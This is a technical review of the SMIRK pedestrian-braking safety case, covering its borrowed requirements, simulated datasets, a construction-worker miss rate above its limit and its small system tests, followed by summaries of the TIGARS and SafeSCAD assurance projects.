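| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% per image | Inspired by the same research |
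| Runs of misses within 80 m | In 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian missed in more than one image | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Error in a pedestrian's position within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

The limit on runs of misses is an improvement on the stop-sign example, which had none. However, in their test tables, Borg and colleagues let up to 3% of sequences fail instead of 1%, and they don't explain the change.

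If accuracy means the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, as it did in the team's tests, then 93% accuracy already limits misses to about 7%, so the 7% limit adds little. The requirements therefore allow the detector to miss the same share of pedestrians at close range, where there is least time to recover, as across the full 80 metres.

Four robustness requirements accompany these limits. The component must work throughout the operational design domain and must identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. None of the four has its own numerical threshold, so the team tested them by applying the performance measures to particular groups, such as children or people running.

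### What borrowed numbers can support

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, in which a component must identify any person in a "defined area" with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues state that the guidance's examples are only for clarification. They credit this example's requirements to Gauerhof and colleagues, whose paper contains no 93% figure. The figure therefore has no published derivation, either for SMIRK or for the detector in the AMLAS example.

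Borg and colleagues report that they validated the figure empirically, first in a feasibility study and later in tests of the whole system. In AMLAS, validating a requirement by simulation means building a system that meets the requirement and checking whether it behaves safely. But in SMIRK's system tests the detector recognised every pedestrian at the first opportunity, so the tests never showed what happens when it misses 7% of images. A better check would be to degrade the detector until it only just met the limit and then count the collisions, which would be fairly easy in a simulator.

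The 4-second threshold has better support. It comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK also follows, and the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which probably explains why most of the limits apply within 80 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in roughly 24 metres, so 4 seconds is early enough.

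SMIRK may brake too early, though. It can brake with full force more than 50 metres before it has to. This does no harm in the simulator, where pedestrians never change speed or direction, so every predicted collision is real. On a real road, many people who walk towards the kerb stop when they reach it, and SMIRK could brake for them unnecessarily. A check of braking distances can't reveal this "ghost braking", because it covers only the hazard of missing a pedestrian.

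The rule about misses in five images also means something different in SMIRK than it did in the work the team borrowed it from. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a camera that takes 30 images a second and a later component that ignores changes lasting only one image. SMIRK uses 10 images a second, so five images last half a second instead of a sixth of a second, and its braking logic does not filter out one-image changes.

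Gauerhof and colleagues require reliable detection at 50 metres because they calculate that a car travelling at 60 km/h and losing 20 km/h each second needs about that distance to stop. The car would actually stop in three seconds, after about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time only if it didn't slow down. The error is on the safe side, and readers can find it because the derivation is published, but they can't check the 93% figure in this way.

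The underlying problem is that SMIRK has no target for acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to include one in the system safety requirements, based on an existing system, a standard or the views of people who know the setting. Taken literally, SMIRK's requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent would allow no failures. The lower-level limits allow some, but nothing between the two levels establishes how many would be acceptable.

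Borrowing the 93% figure weakens SMIRK's safety argument, because the evidence can support a claim that the detector meets that limit but not that a car with such a detector is safe enough. The figure may still turn out to be reasonable, and borrowing it made SMIRK easier to compare with earlier research. It was a sensible shortcut for a demonstrator whose main purpose is to show how a safety case fits together.

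### Inspections as evidence

To show that the requirements were valid, the team relied mainly on Fagan inspections, a formal document review method from the 1970s. It held one for the system requirements and one for the data specification. Each reviewer received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, read the document alone, and noted problems. Two weeks later, the reviewers met online, compared their findings and went through the whole document. The lead authors then revised it, and the reviewers who had raised each problem confirmed that the revision fixed it.

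The team also compared the separate lists to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers have found 25, so about five probably remain.

During the inspections, reviewers noticed that nothing required the detector to work for people of every size and appearance, so the team added a requirement for each. The size requirement gave the team more reason to examine in the safety case how well SMIRK detects children.

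Still, all the reviewers came from the organisations that built SMIRK. Capture-recapture also works only for problems that at least some reviewers can see, so it can't detect a blind spot they all share. And experts need an experiment or a calculation to determine whether 93% is high enough, because they can't tell from reading a document, however carefully.

### Eight figures and five shapes

The team generated all its images in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures: three women, three men, a male construction worker and a boy. For each figure, the team scripted 616 scenarios:

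- In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road. These combine two directions, four speeds (1 to 4 metres per second), seven angles and ten starting distances (10 to 100 metres).
- In the other 56, the figure moves along the road, towards or away from the car. These combine two directions, four speeds and seven positions across the road.

The dataset contains 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and another 100 in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. In every scenario, the car stands still and its camera takes 10 images a second. The images, labels and related files take up about 185 GB.

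The team put different figures and shapes in each of the three data sets that AMLAS requires.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

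This separation makes the final test more demanding. The scenes are so alike that, if the same figure appeared in both training and verification, the detector could pass largely by recognising images very similar to those it was trained on. However, the separation also means that the detector learned from only three figures, none of them a child. This is useful for testing whether it can cope with unfamiliar people, but a manufacturer would be unlikely to leave children out of the training data.

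### Turning data properties into checks

Gauerhof and colleagues asked for a "sufficient" range of pedestrians, distances and conditions. The SMIRK team dropped "sufficient", because nobody can test for it, and stated what the data had to contain. The team wrote 20 data requirements, grouped under the four data properties in AMLAS.

| Property | Examples of requirements | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|
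| Relevance | Images show the road from the car's camera position; no more than one pedestrian | Code reviews and a manual look at sample images |
| Completeness | Every type of pedestrian in the domain; distances from 10 to 100 m; speeds from standing still to 15 km/h | Plots of distances, positions in the image and box shapes |
| Balance | Fair representation by gender and age; both positive and negative examples | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures |
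| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary | Labels taken directly from the simulator, plus a manual sample |

The team also automated some of the checks. For example, software could flag a batch of night-time images because their colours differed from the rest of the data.

Precise requirements make gaps in the data easier to find, including some that the team doesn't mention. The data must include people who are standing still, but the slowest speed in the 616 scenarios is 1 metre per second. The team inferred from the variety of box shapes that it had covered the range of speeds, but that variety indicates only walking and running. Borg and colleagues themselves say that some detection systems are known to have difficulty with stationary pedestrians. The data must also reflect the effects of system failures, such as a degraded sensor, but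 the scripts vary only the figure's appearance and movement.

The check on balance is also weaker than it looks, because it pools all three data sets. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in the combined data, men 50% and women 37.5%. The team compares these shares with deaths in Swedish pedestrian accidents, of which people under 20 account for 12%, men for 57% and women for 31%. The development data, the only part from which the detector learned, contains two men, one woman and no children. The catalogue also limited the choice of pedestrians, since it contained no girls and no female road workers.

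Real images would have caused different problems. Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their own requirements and found that it failed many of them. It had no fog and no running pedestrians, and most people were already too close to the car. A detector trained on it had an average miss rate of 29%, which rose to 47% for the smallest pedestrians. A simulator lets a team produce the images its requirements specify, with perfect labels, but this does not show that those requirements would be enough for the variety of a real road.

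### Why negative examples were hard to specify

A pedestrian detector also has to learn from examples of things that are not pedestrians. Ordinary road footage already contains many of these, such as trees, signs, shadows and animals. In SMIRK's simulator, objects appear only if someone scripts them, and the background barely changes apart from drifting clouds.

The team therefore had to add negative examples. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of these show an empty road. Only 0.23% of the development images contain a cylinder, but the team found that the detector needed these images to learn to tell people from simple shapes.

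The data requirements give little guidance on how many negative examples to include or what they should show. One requires "both positive and negative examples". The team added it mainly to match earlier work and to answer questions that safety assessors might ask. A table in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, links data requirements to ML safety requirements. This requirement is the only one of the 20 missing from the table. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

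The narrow range of negative examples is probably the most serious weakness in the data, because these examples provide the evidence about ghost braking, the hazard that drivers can do least about. A detector that ignores five plain shapes in an empty landscape may still react to a deer, a scarecrow or a road sign. The radar data are similarly limited. All the shapes share one simple radar signature and all the pedestrians share another, and Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed their system test results.

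It also limits what SOTIF validation can achieve. Engineers are supposed to look for hazards that nobody has foreseen, but a simulator that contains only scripted objects reveals few of them.

### The work behind a minimal safety case

AMLAS calls for 34 separate artefacts, including descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs, test results and arguments. SMIRK needed all 34 to cover one pedestrian on an empty road, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the safety case is large even for such a restricted system. They don't report how many hours the work took, so a company couldn't use the project to estimate its own costs.

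The team had to agree on what the measurements meant. They counted a detection as correct only if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. If YOLOv5 found a real pedestrian but drew the box badly, the result counted as a false positive. In one image, a single visible pixel below a person's arm probably made the true box much larger, so a reasonable detection failed. Newcomers found it hard to accept that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team eventually reserved that term for the detector and used "ghost braking" for needless braking by the car. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on the subject.

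Choosing the best version of the detector also required a safety decision. YOLOv5's default selection score gives 90% of its weight to an average over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards very precise boxes. The SMIRK team used only the 0.5 cut-off because a safety assessor would find it easier to understand. That seems reasonable for a system that mainly has to decide whether a person is there, but developers who keep the default may not realise they have made a choice.

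Legal worries were harder to resolve. The industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stop a research project completely. The team removed most of the record of which partner contributed what, and added disclaimers. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in real vehicles and disclaims liability for injury or death. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise threatens the validity of their work. A manufacturer couldn't do the same, because someone has to take responsibility for a safety case before a car goes on sale.

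Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most if SMIRK moves to a real car, and they believe the requirements would carry over. That belief seems optimistic, because the 4-second threshold depends heavily on pedestrians never changing course. The software would also need rewriting, because the team used Python, which is convenient for research but a poor choice for safety-critical programs.

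Keeping the evidence available was difficult. GitHub, which hosts the code, recommends keeping projects below 5 GB, and no partner volunteered to store 185 GB of data indefinitely. After long negotiations, the non-profit organisation AI Sweden agreed to host the data. RISE took responsibility for the code, but research funding usually ends with the project. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *SMIRK* lists the last change to the code as more than two years old.

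AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* includes 104 additional sequences in which several pedestrians cross at once. SMIRK's safety case doesn't cover such scenes, and its rule of permanently ignoring a rejected object relies on only one object being in view.

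## Pedestrian braking in simulation: test results and remaining uncertainty

The SMIRK team tested its detector on 208,884 verification images, then ran the complete braking system through 38 simulated scenarios. Infotiv engineers led the testing and had no part in developing the detector, which Semcon built with support from RISE. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. They published enough detail for readers to check this, and the published results show two problems that they don't discuss. SMIRK passed one requirement only because the team tested it against a looser limit than it had originally set, and it missed one of the three test figures far more often than the other two.

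### Results on the verification images

The team compared the detector on its own with the detector plus the autoencoder, the second network that rejects objects unlike the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165 images) | 3.2% (2,927 images) |
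| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% in the tests | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector made twice as many false detections as the limit allows. The team had chosen a confidence cut-off of 0.448 to keep the detector under the limit with some margin, but had used development images in which the only shape was a cylinder. The detector did worse on shapes it had never seen, with a false-detection rate of 0.42% on the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres, and 0.21% on the verification data, which contained cubes and pyramids. The autoencoder then rejected all of these shapes. The 23 remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, so braking for them would have been correct.

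The per-image rate understates the detector's weakness. Across all distances, the detector made 990 false detections, 534 in scenarios with people and 456 in scenarios with the cube or the pyramid, which account for only 1,000 images. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have misclassified a shape as a person in almost half of those 1,000 images. The overall rate stays low because more than 99% of the images come from pedestrian scenarios, and the team could have lowered it further just by adding more of them.

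SMIRK does not meet its own specification's limit on runs of misses. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of five-image sequences contained two or more misses. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass under the looser limit in their test tables. The detector alone would have met both limits.

The same figure shows that misses cluster. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual share is six times that, so the concern about clustering in the stop-sign example applies here too.

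The 94.4% in the top row understates SMIRK's performance because the team divided by all images within 80 metres, including nearly 5,900 with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. SMIRK found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one.

### The construction worker

Because of the autoencoder, SMIRK lost 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres. The team also broke down its results by type of pedestrian, but the verification data contain only one simulated woman, one child and one man.

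| Figure | Correct detections lost to the autoencoder | Missed within 50 m, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 13 | Under 0.3% |
| Child | 203 | About 1% |
| Male construction worker | 2,546 | 8.3% to 8.5% |

The worker's miss rate is above the 7% limit. The paper doesn't give this rate, but it can be calculated from the published counts, since each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images at that range. Borg and colleagues wrote the limit for pedestrians in general, so SMIRK still passes on average. But they also used the performance limits to check its robustness requirements group by group. They did this for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met the limits. Most of the trouble with children arises more than 80 metres away, where the limits don't apply, while the worker is the difficult case within 50 metres.

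Clothing is the likely reason. The training figures wore casual, business-casual and business clothes. The woman's business clothes and the child's jeans and sweatshirt resemble those, but work clothes probably don't. The team trained the autoencoder to reject things that look unfamiliar, and it did. This would be a serious fault on a real road, because construction workers spend more time near traffic than most people.

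This problem appeared only in the verification data, which supports the AMLAS rule of hiding those data from the developers. In the internal tests, the autoencoder removed only 21 correct detections, because both figures were dressed much like the ones in the training data. However, finding a problem with hidden data helps only if someone looks at the results for each group and acts on them.

The autoencoder also rejected running pedestrians about twice as often as walking ones. People partly outside the camera's view were already hard to detect. SMIRK missed them in 16% of images with the detector alone and 22% with the autoencoder.

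### Trading missed pedestrians for ghost braking

The team had a reasonable argument for accepting more misses, because a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The autoencoder greatly reduces the risk of ghost braking and leaves the average miss rate at less than half the permitted level.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often a car meets pedestrians compared with other objects. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder rejected all 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones (1.4%), or nine correct detections for every false one. But 97% of the images contain a pedestrian. On a quiet country road, most of the objects that a radar picks up would be something else, and the autoencoder would prevent more false alarms for each pedestrian it rejected.

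The team set the autoencoder's threshold so that the number of images it rejected roughly equalled the number of unusual images in part of the development data. This rule is convenient, but it balances image counts rather than harm. To account for harm, a manufacturer would need to estimate how often the car encounters pedestrians and other objects, and how likely each kind of error is to injure someone.

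In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) of the University of York review this kind of check. Paterson is also an AMLAS author. They warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They point out that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, and that engineers should judge the balance between different errors by its effect on the safety of the whole system. For example, the construction worker is unfamiliar to the autoencoder, and the safe response is to brake for him, but SMIRK does nothing when an input is unfamiliar.

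Hodge and colleagues also describe a gap in performance between inputs very different from the training data and inputs that closely resemble it. Cubes and pyramids are an easy test because they look nothing like people. A shop dummy or a statue would be much harder, and SMIRK's perfect record on shapes is little evidence of how it would handle either.

The image counts may also understate the effect on complete encounters. In the running system a rejection is permanent, but the tests seem to have judged each image separately. SMIRK lost no detections beyond 50 metres, although some of the figures walk from 10 metres away to 100, and a permanent rejection at close range would have caused losses beyond 50 metres too. The number of affected scenarios matters more than the number of images, and the worker's 2,546 lost detections could come from a few of his 616 scenarios or from most of them.

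### Switching off the autoencoder within 10 metres

At close range, the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell the cylinder from a person. The team attributes this to the training images, few of which showed pedestrians up close. It compared using the autoencoder at every distance with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. The results were much better beyond 30 metres, but that choice would have left a large area in front of the car without the check, so the team settled on 10 metres as a compromise.

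Closer than that, SMIRK relies on the detector and its hand-written rules. Earlier rejections still apply, so this mainly affects objects that first appear close to the car. For these, SMIRK loses most of its protection against ghost braking. It is also less likely to ignore a real person, and braking unnecessarily may be the better error when the driver has almost no time to react. The tests provide little evidence either way, because the data requirements covered only distances between 10 and 100 metres.

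### Thirty-eight simulated scenarios

The team then tested the complete system, including the radar and brakes, in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. It varied the figure, starting position, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. These conditions allow 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for shapes. To reduce the number of tests, the team used pairwise testing, in which every pair of conditions should occur in at least one test. For example, one test might combine a child with a fast car, and another a child with a long distance.

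SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. It never braked for a shape. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. The software took at most 52 milliseconds per image, within the limit of 100.

Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision:

- A woman started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second. The car slowed sharply and hit her at 3.1 metres per second.
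- Another woman started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second.

Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. That criterion is fair up to a point, since no system can avoid every collision when a pedestrian appears at short range. Borg and colleagues attribute both collisions to the short starting distance.

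That doesn't fully explain the faster collision. If the woman ran at 3 metres per second and the brakes took full effect at once, slowing the car by 8 metres per second each second, the car would have hit her at about 3 or 4 metres per second. In the test it barely slowed, so braking must have come too late to matter. The recorded delay was zero, but the team measured it from when the radar first reported an object less than 4 seconds from collision, so it would be zero even if the radar reported her late.

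The list of scenarios also lacks the full pairwise coverage that Borg and colleagues report. Six figures and five directions of movement make 30 pairs, but the 25 tests cover only 21 of them. All nine missing pairs involve someone moving straight towards the car or straight away from it, and the only scenario with a person running straight towards the car is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed. None of the 13 shape scenarios has an object that stands still or starts in the road, although the team had listed both conditions. A stationary object in the lane is one of the most obvious possible causes of unnecessary braking.

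### What samples of this size can support

The many images in the verification set come from 1,848 scenarios with just three people and 40 scenarios with shapes. A figure walking 90 metres at 1 metre per second can produce about 900 images, each nearly identical to the last. Because slow walkers produce more images than runners, they have more influence on the averages.

The 3.2% miss rate is uncertain because the test images show only three figures. The rate was under 0.3% for one figure and more than 8% for another, so a different three could have produced a very different average. For testing how SMIRK handles differences in people's appearance, the sample size is closer to three than to 200,000, and the margin of error is much larger than the roughly 0.1 percentage points that would apply if every image were independent.

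The system tests are a small sample too. Suppose the 13 shape scenarios were a random and independent sample of the situations in which SMIRK might brake for an object. If it braked wrongly in a share p of those situations, the chance of seeing no failures in 13 tests would be:

(1 − p)¹³

If the true failure rate were about 21%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%, so even a perfect result couldn't rule out a rate of up to 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%. For the pedestrian scenarios, two collisions in 25 would be compatible with a true collision rate between 1% and 26%.

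These bounds are only illustrative, because the team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of conditions rather than to represent ordinary driving. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to find faults with few tests, but it can't show how often a fault will occur on the road. The repeats with small random changes add little evidence, since each one closely resembles a test that SMIRK had already passed.

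Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid of scenarios isn't the best way to find a system's weaknesses. They describe it as a necessary starting point and suggest adding search algorithms, which use the results of earlier tests to look for scenarios more likely to cause a collision. Given the two collisions in the pedestrian scenarios, short distances and people moving towards the car would be a good place to start the search.

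### The claim of sufficient evidence

Borg and colleagues say their work shows how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain. They also list serious limits on their work. They tested SMIRK in only one simulator, without the other driver-assistance systems found in a modern car. In earlier research, members of the team ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. The team recommends porting SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulated tests with tests of physical cars.

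Some of these limitations don't contradict the claim, because the domain is a simulated road. The gaps in the evidence for that simulated road are more serious. SMIRK exceeded its miss limit for the construction worker, one of the pedestrians the team included in the domain. It also exceeded the limit on runs of misses as originally written.

Independence is another weak point. Infotiv led the verification, but the paper's first three authors made the final decision that SMIRK passed two of the requirement tests, on identifying pedestrians and ignoring shapes. These authors work at RISE and Semcon, the organisations that developed the detector. The journal's peer reviewers provided the outside review of the whole safety case, but they don't have the duties or access of a professional safety assessor.

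The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on an empty simulated road in clear weather, SMIRK detects most pedestrians almost all of the time and ignores a few simple shapes. A careful team could probably fix the remaining problems by adding a worker to the training data, restoring the 1% limit and investigating the faster collision. Few companies publish enough detail for outsiders to suggest such fixes. RISE also provides commands for repeating the evaluations, although the system tests require the commercial simulator.

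### Reuse and citation since 2023

Later researchers have mostly used SMIRK's data rather than its safety case. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning* (2024) used the simulated scenarios to develop an efficient way to recognise pedestrian crossings in video. Simulation let the researchers control factors such as the vehicle's roll. They also used recordings from real roads in the Zenseact Open Dataset.

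*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) found that SMIRK's data do not adequately represent inner-city junctions, because each scene contains only one pedestrian. SMIRK's makers never intended it for cities, so this is a limit on reuse more than a criticism of the safety case. Gu and colleagues created the MoreSMIRK scenes, with up to three people crossing from each side, and used them as a reference for classifying 158 real crossings filmed in Canada. For people crossing alone, their method correctly identified the type of crossing in 85% of left-to-right cases and 80% of right-to-left cases.

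Their system was different, but its errors are relevant to SMIRK. In one video, it mistook a person printed on the side of a tram for a pedestrian. SMIRK's tests contain nothing like this, and an autoencoder trained to accept images that look like people might well accept the picture too. Other errors involved pedestrians far from the camera, which is also where SMIRK had the most difficulty with the child.

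Other papers have cited the safety case but given it little scrutiny. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions SMIRK as an example of existing assurance methods applied to driving. That paper is about cars that follow instructions in ordinary language, where the software must also recognise and refuse a dangerous request from a passenger. SMIRK's two hazards include nothing comparable.

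*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, presents SMIRK as a good example of how to connect a safety case to a check that runs while the system is in use. According to the review, the autoencoder triggers a safety response that stops unreliable outputs from influencing the car. This is accurate for a cone or a pyramid, but for the construction worker, the autoencoder blocks a correct detection and the car does not brake.

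## Gap analysis and driver experiments in the road-vehicle demonstrators

SMIRK's developers measured how often their detector failed, but they had no way to convert that failure rate into a risk for the whole car. Two driving projects supported by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme worked on parts of that problem. TIGARS looked for gaps between the evidence a self-driving car's safety case would need and the evidence anyone could yet supply. SafeSCAD put a neural network's error rates into a mathematical model of a car and its driver, then used the model to compute when the car should alert the driver.

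Neither project applied AMLAS or SACE. TIGARS published its report in February 2020, a year before AMLAS appeared. SafeSCAD's main papers date from 2020 to 2024, and the one on its method for computing the alerts cites neither AMLAS nor SACE. Both projects had looser links to York's guidance. The TIGARS team mapped its findings to the programme's Body of Knowledge, a collection of advice on assurance. SafeSCAD contributed to the same collection, and the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* lists a paper on image-classifier robustness whose first author, Paterson, also helped write AMLAS.

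### How TIGARS looked for gaps

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), describe work by the safety consultancy Adelard, City University in London, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz. According to the University of York, the TIGARS project began with a workshop where British and Japanese partners identified gaps in the assurance of an experimental vehicle. They later ran trials with a TIGARS vehicle and did research with a donkey car, a small self-driving model car.

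The team outlined a safety case for a generic self-driving car to compare existing practice with what a learning system needs. They used Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), an alternative to Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim was that the car meets its key properties, such as safety. The team broke this down into claims about subsystems and then about a single learned component. At each level, they looked for techniques that could supply the evidence and identified gaps where the available techniques fell short.

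Each step in CAE also needs a "side claim" explaining why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Bloomfield and colleagues often left these out of their outline for brevity, but accept that a real safety case would need them. Side claims can be the hardest part to write. In the stop-sign example, the missing side claim is that a detector that finds signs in 95% of frames will rarely miss a sign altogether.

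### What the team found missing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that engineers should first set requirements for the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud computers, and then divide them among vehicles and components. An analysis of one car could miss a failure that stops vehicles across a city. They suggest combining STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, with FRAM, a method for tracing how normal variation in one activity affects others.

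Dividing the requirements is difficult because carmakers buy many components off the shelf and safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers can't say that an image-recognition program is safe in itself, so they need claims about properties such as its timing and reliability. AMLAS and SACE later included this step in the process, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins still found little detailed guidance on it in 2025.

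Bloomfield and colleagues judged existing testing methods too immature to support claims about how a learned component behaves. They don't accept proofs about small changes to a single input as evidence that the whole system is robust. They suggest that it may never be possible to verify some vision algorithms against the properties that matter for safety, but they are more hopeful about verifying software that plans a car's movements.

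The team also found gaps in ordinary software. Developers process data and train models with long chains of programs, often written in Python, and a fault in one program can affect the finished model. Static analysis tools look for such faults without running the code, but the team found none for Python that used formal methods. It advised companies without suitable tools to consider rewriting safety-critical software in another language.

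The team wanted developers to justify the role of each simulator and establish how far they could trust it. Developers who changed the car's software to run it in the simulator would also have to show that the results still applied to the car.

Because learned perception is so hard to verify, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering a safety monitor, a simpler system that detects when the car is close to danger and acts. They describe three kinds:

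- Environment monitors look for conditions in which the network performs badly, such as bad weather.
- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the network, such as unusual patterns of activation.
- Behaviour monitors check whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

A monitor is useful only if engineers can define a region of operation that is safe, still practical and easier to assure than the network. The car must also detect when it has left this region and recover. SMIRK's autoencoder does poorly by this standard because it is also a neural network and triggers no recovery. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. Fog, for example, can affect a camera and a laser sensor at once.

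These findings rest mainly on expert analysis and small experiments. They are good evidence of what was missing in 2020, but they don't measure how much risk each gap adds. An outline safety case for a generic car also can't show how much work a full one would take.

### The SafeSCAD driver study

Cars with Level 3 automation drive themselves in some conditions, but may signal the driver to take over when those conditions end. By then the driver may be reading or looking at a phone. SafeSCAD, a project by researchers at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York, aimed to predict whether the driver could respond and to issue alerts early enough to help.

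Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) collected the data for *DeepTake* in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, participants talked to passengers, used a phone, read or solved arithmetic problems. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked, and other sensors measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which changes with stress. The researchers added data from the car and questionnaires about workload and stress. They used only data from the 10 seconds before each takeover request, so that a car could make the same prediction before asking the driver to take over.

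They trained three neural networks to predict different parts of the response:

| Prediction | Number of classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver responds | 2 | 96% |
| How long the driver takes | 3 | 93% |
| How well the driver then controls the car | 3 | 83% |

Earlier systems for predicting takeover time or quality reached 61% to 79%, but their data and classes differed, so the comparison is rough. The new networks also did better than six other machine-learning models. However, these figures don't distinguish between judging a distracted driver ready and alerting an attentive one, and the first error is much more dangerous.

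The way the researchers divided the data may also overstate the performance of the network that SafeSCAD later used to classify drivers' attentiveness. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, used 60% of the driver data for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% for testing. Because they split the data by share rather than by driver, the same people could appear in both the training and test data. If they do, the test measures how well the network handles new moments with familiar drivers, and it might do worse with new drivers. SMIRK's team avoided this problem by testing on figures that were not in the training data.

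### From a confusion matrix to a wrong handover

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's right and wrong answers for each true class. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a network classifies drivers as ready or not ready to take over, and the car hands over control only if the driver is classified as ready.

| True state of the driver | Network answers "ready" | Network answers "not ready" | Total |
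|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Not ready | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The network is right in 940 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 94%. The more important figure for safety is in the second row: it mistakes an unready driver for a ready one in 20 of 200 cases, or 10%. If drivers on the road are also unready at 20% of takeover requests, then:

P(wrong handover) = P(driver not ready) × P(network answers "ready" | driver not ready)

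= 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The car therefore hands over to an unready driver in 2% of requests. It also withholds control from a ready driver in 4% of requests (0.80 × 0.05), which may force it to stop or keep driving in conditions it can't handle.

The 10% error rate is an estimate based on 20 errors in 200 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 15%, which would put wrong handovers between 1.2% and 3%. A formal model that treats 10% as exact leaves out this uncertainty.

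### Computing when to alert the driver

Calinescu and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to a whole journey with a method called DeepDECS. Their system doesn't decide when to hand over. It decides when to use visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts to keep the driver attentive enough to take over. The method has three stages:

1. Engineers run the network on test data and count its errors in confusion matrices.
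2. They build a Markov model of the car and driver as if the network were always right. The model describes which alerts are on, whether the driver is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the chances of moving from one situation to another. Software then adds the network's possible errors, using the rates from the first stage.
3. A search program tries different rules for which alerts to use after each answer from the network. For each set of rules, model-checking software calculates the expected risk to the journey and nuisance to the driver. The program keeps the rules that meet the limits on both and offer the best trade-offs between them.

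The car can also check each of the network's answers as it drives. One check tests whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8, and another tests whether a small change in the input could alter the answer. Engineers count errors separately for answers that pass and answers that fail. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* explains that this lets the controller react confidently to answers that pass and cautiously to the rest.

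Calinescu and colleagues give actual counts for a second application, a mobile robot that has to avoid collisions. When the robot wasn't on a collision course, its network classified the situation correctly in 95% of cases that passed the confidence check, but only 50% of those that failed it. Their worked example mistakenly divides by the number of cases in each group instead of the number of all cases of the same true class, so the probabilities for each class add up to 2 instead of 1. The software takes the original counts as input, so the mistake probably affects only the printed example.

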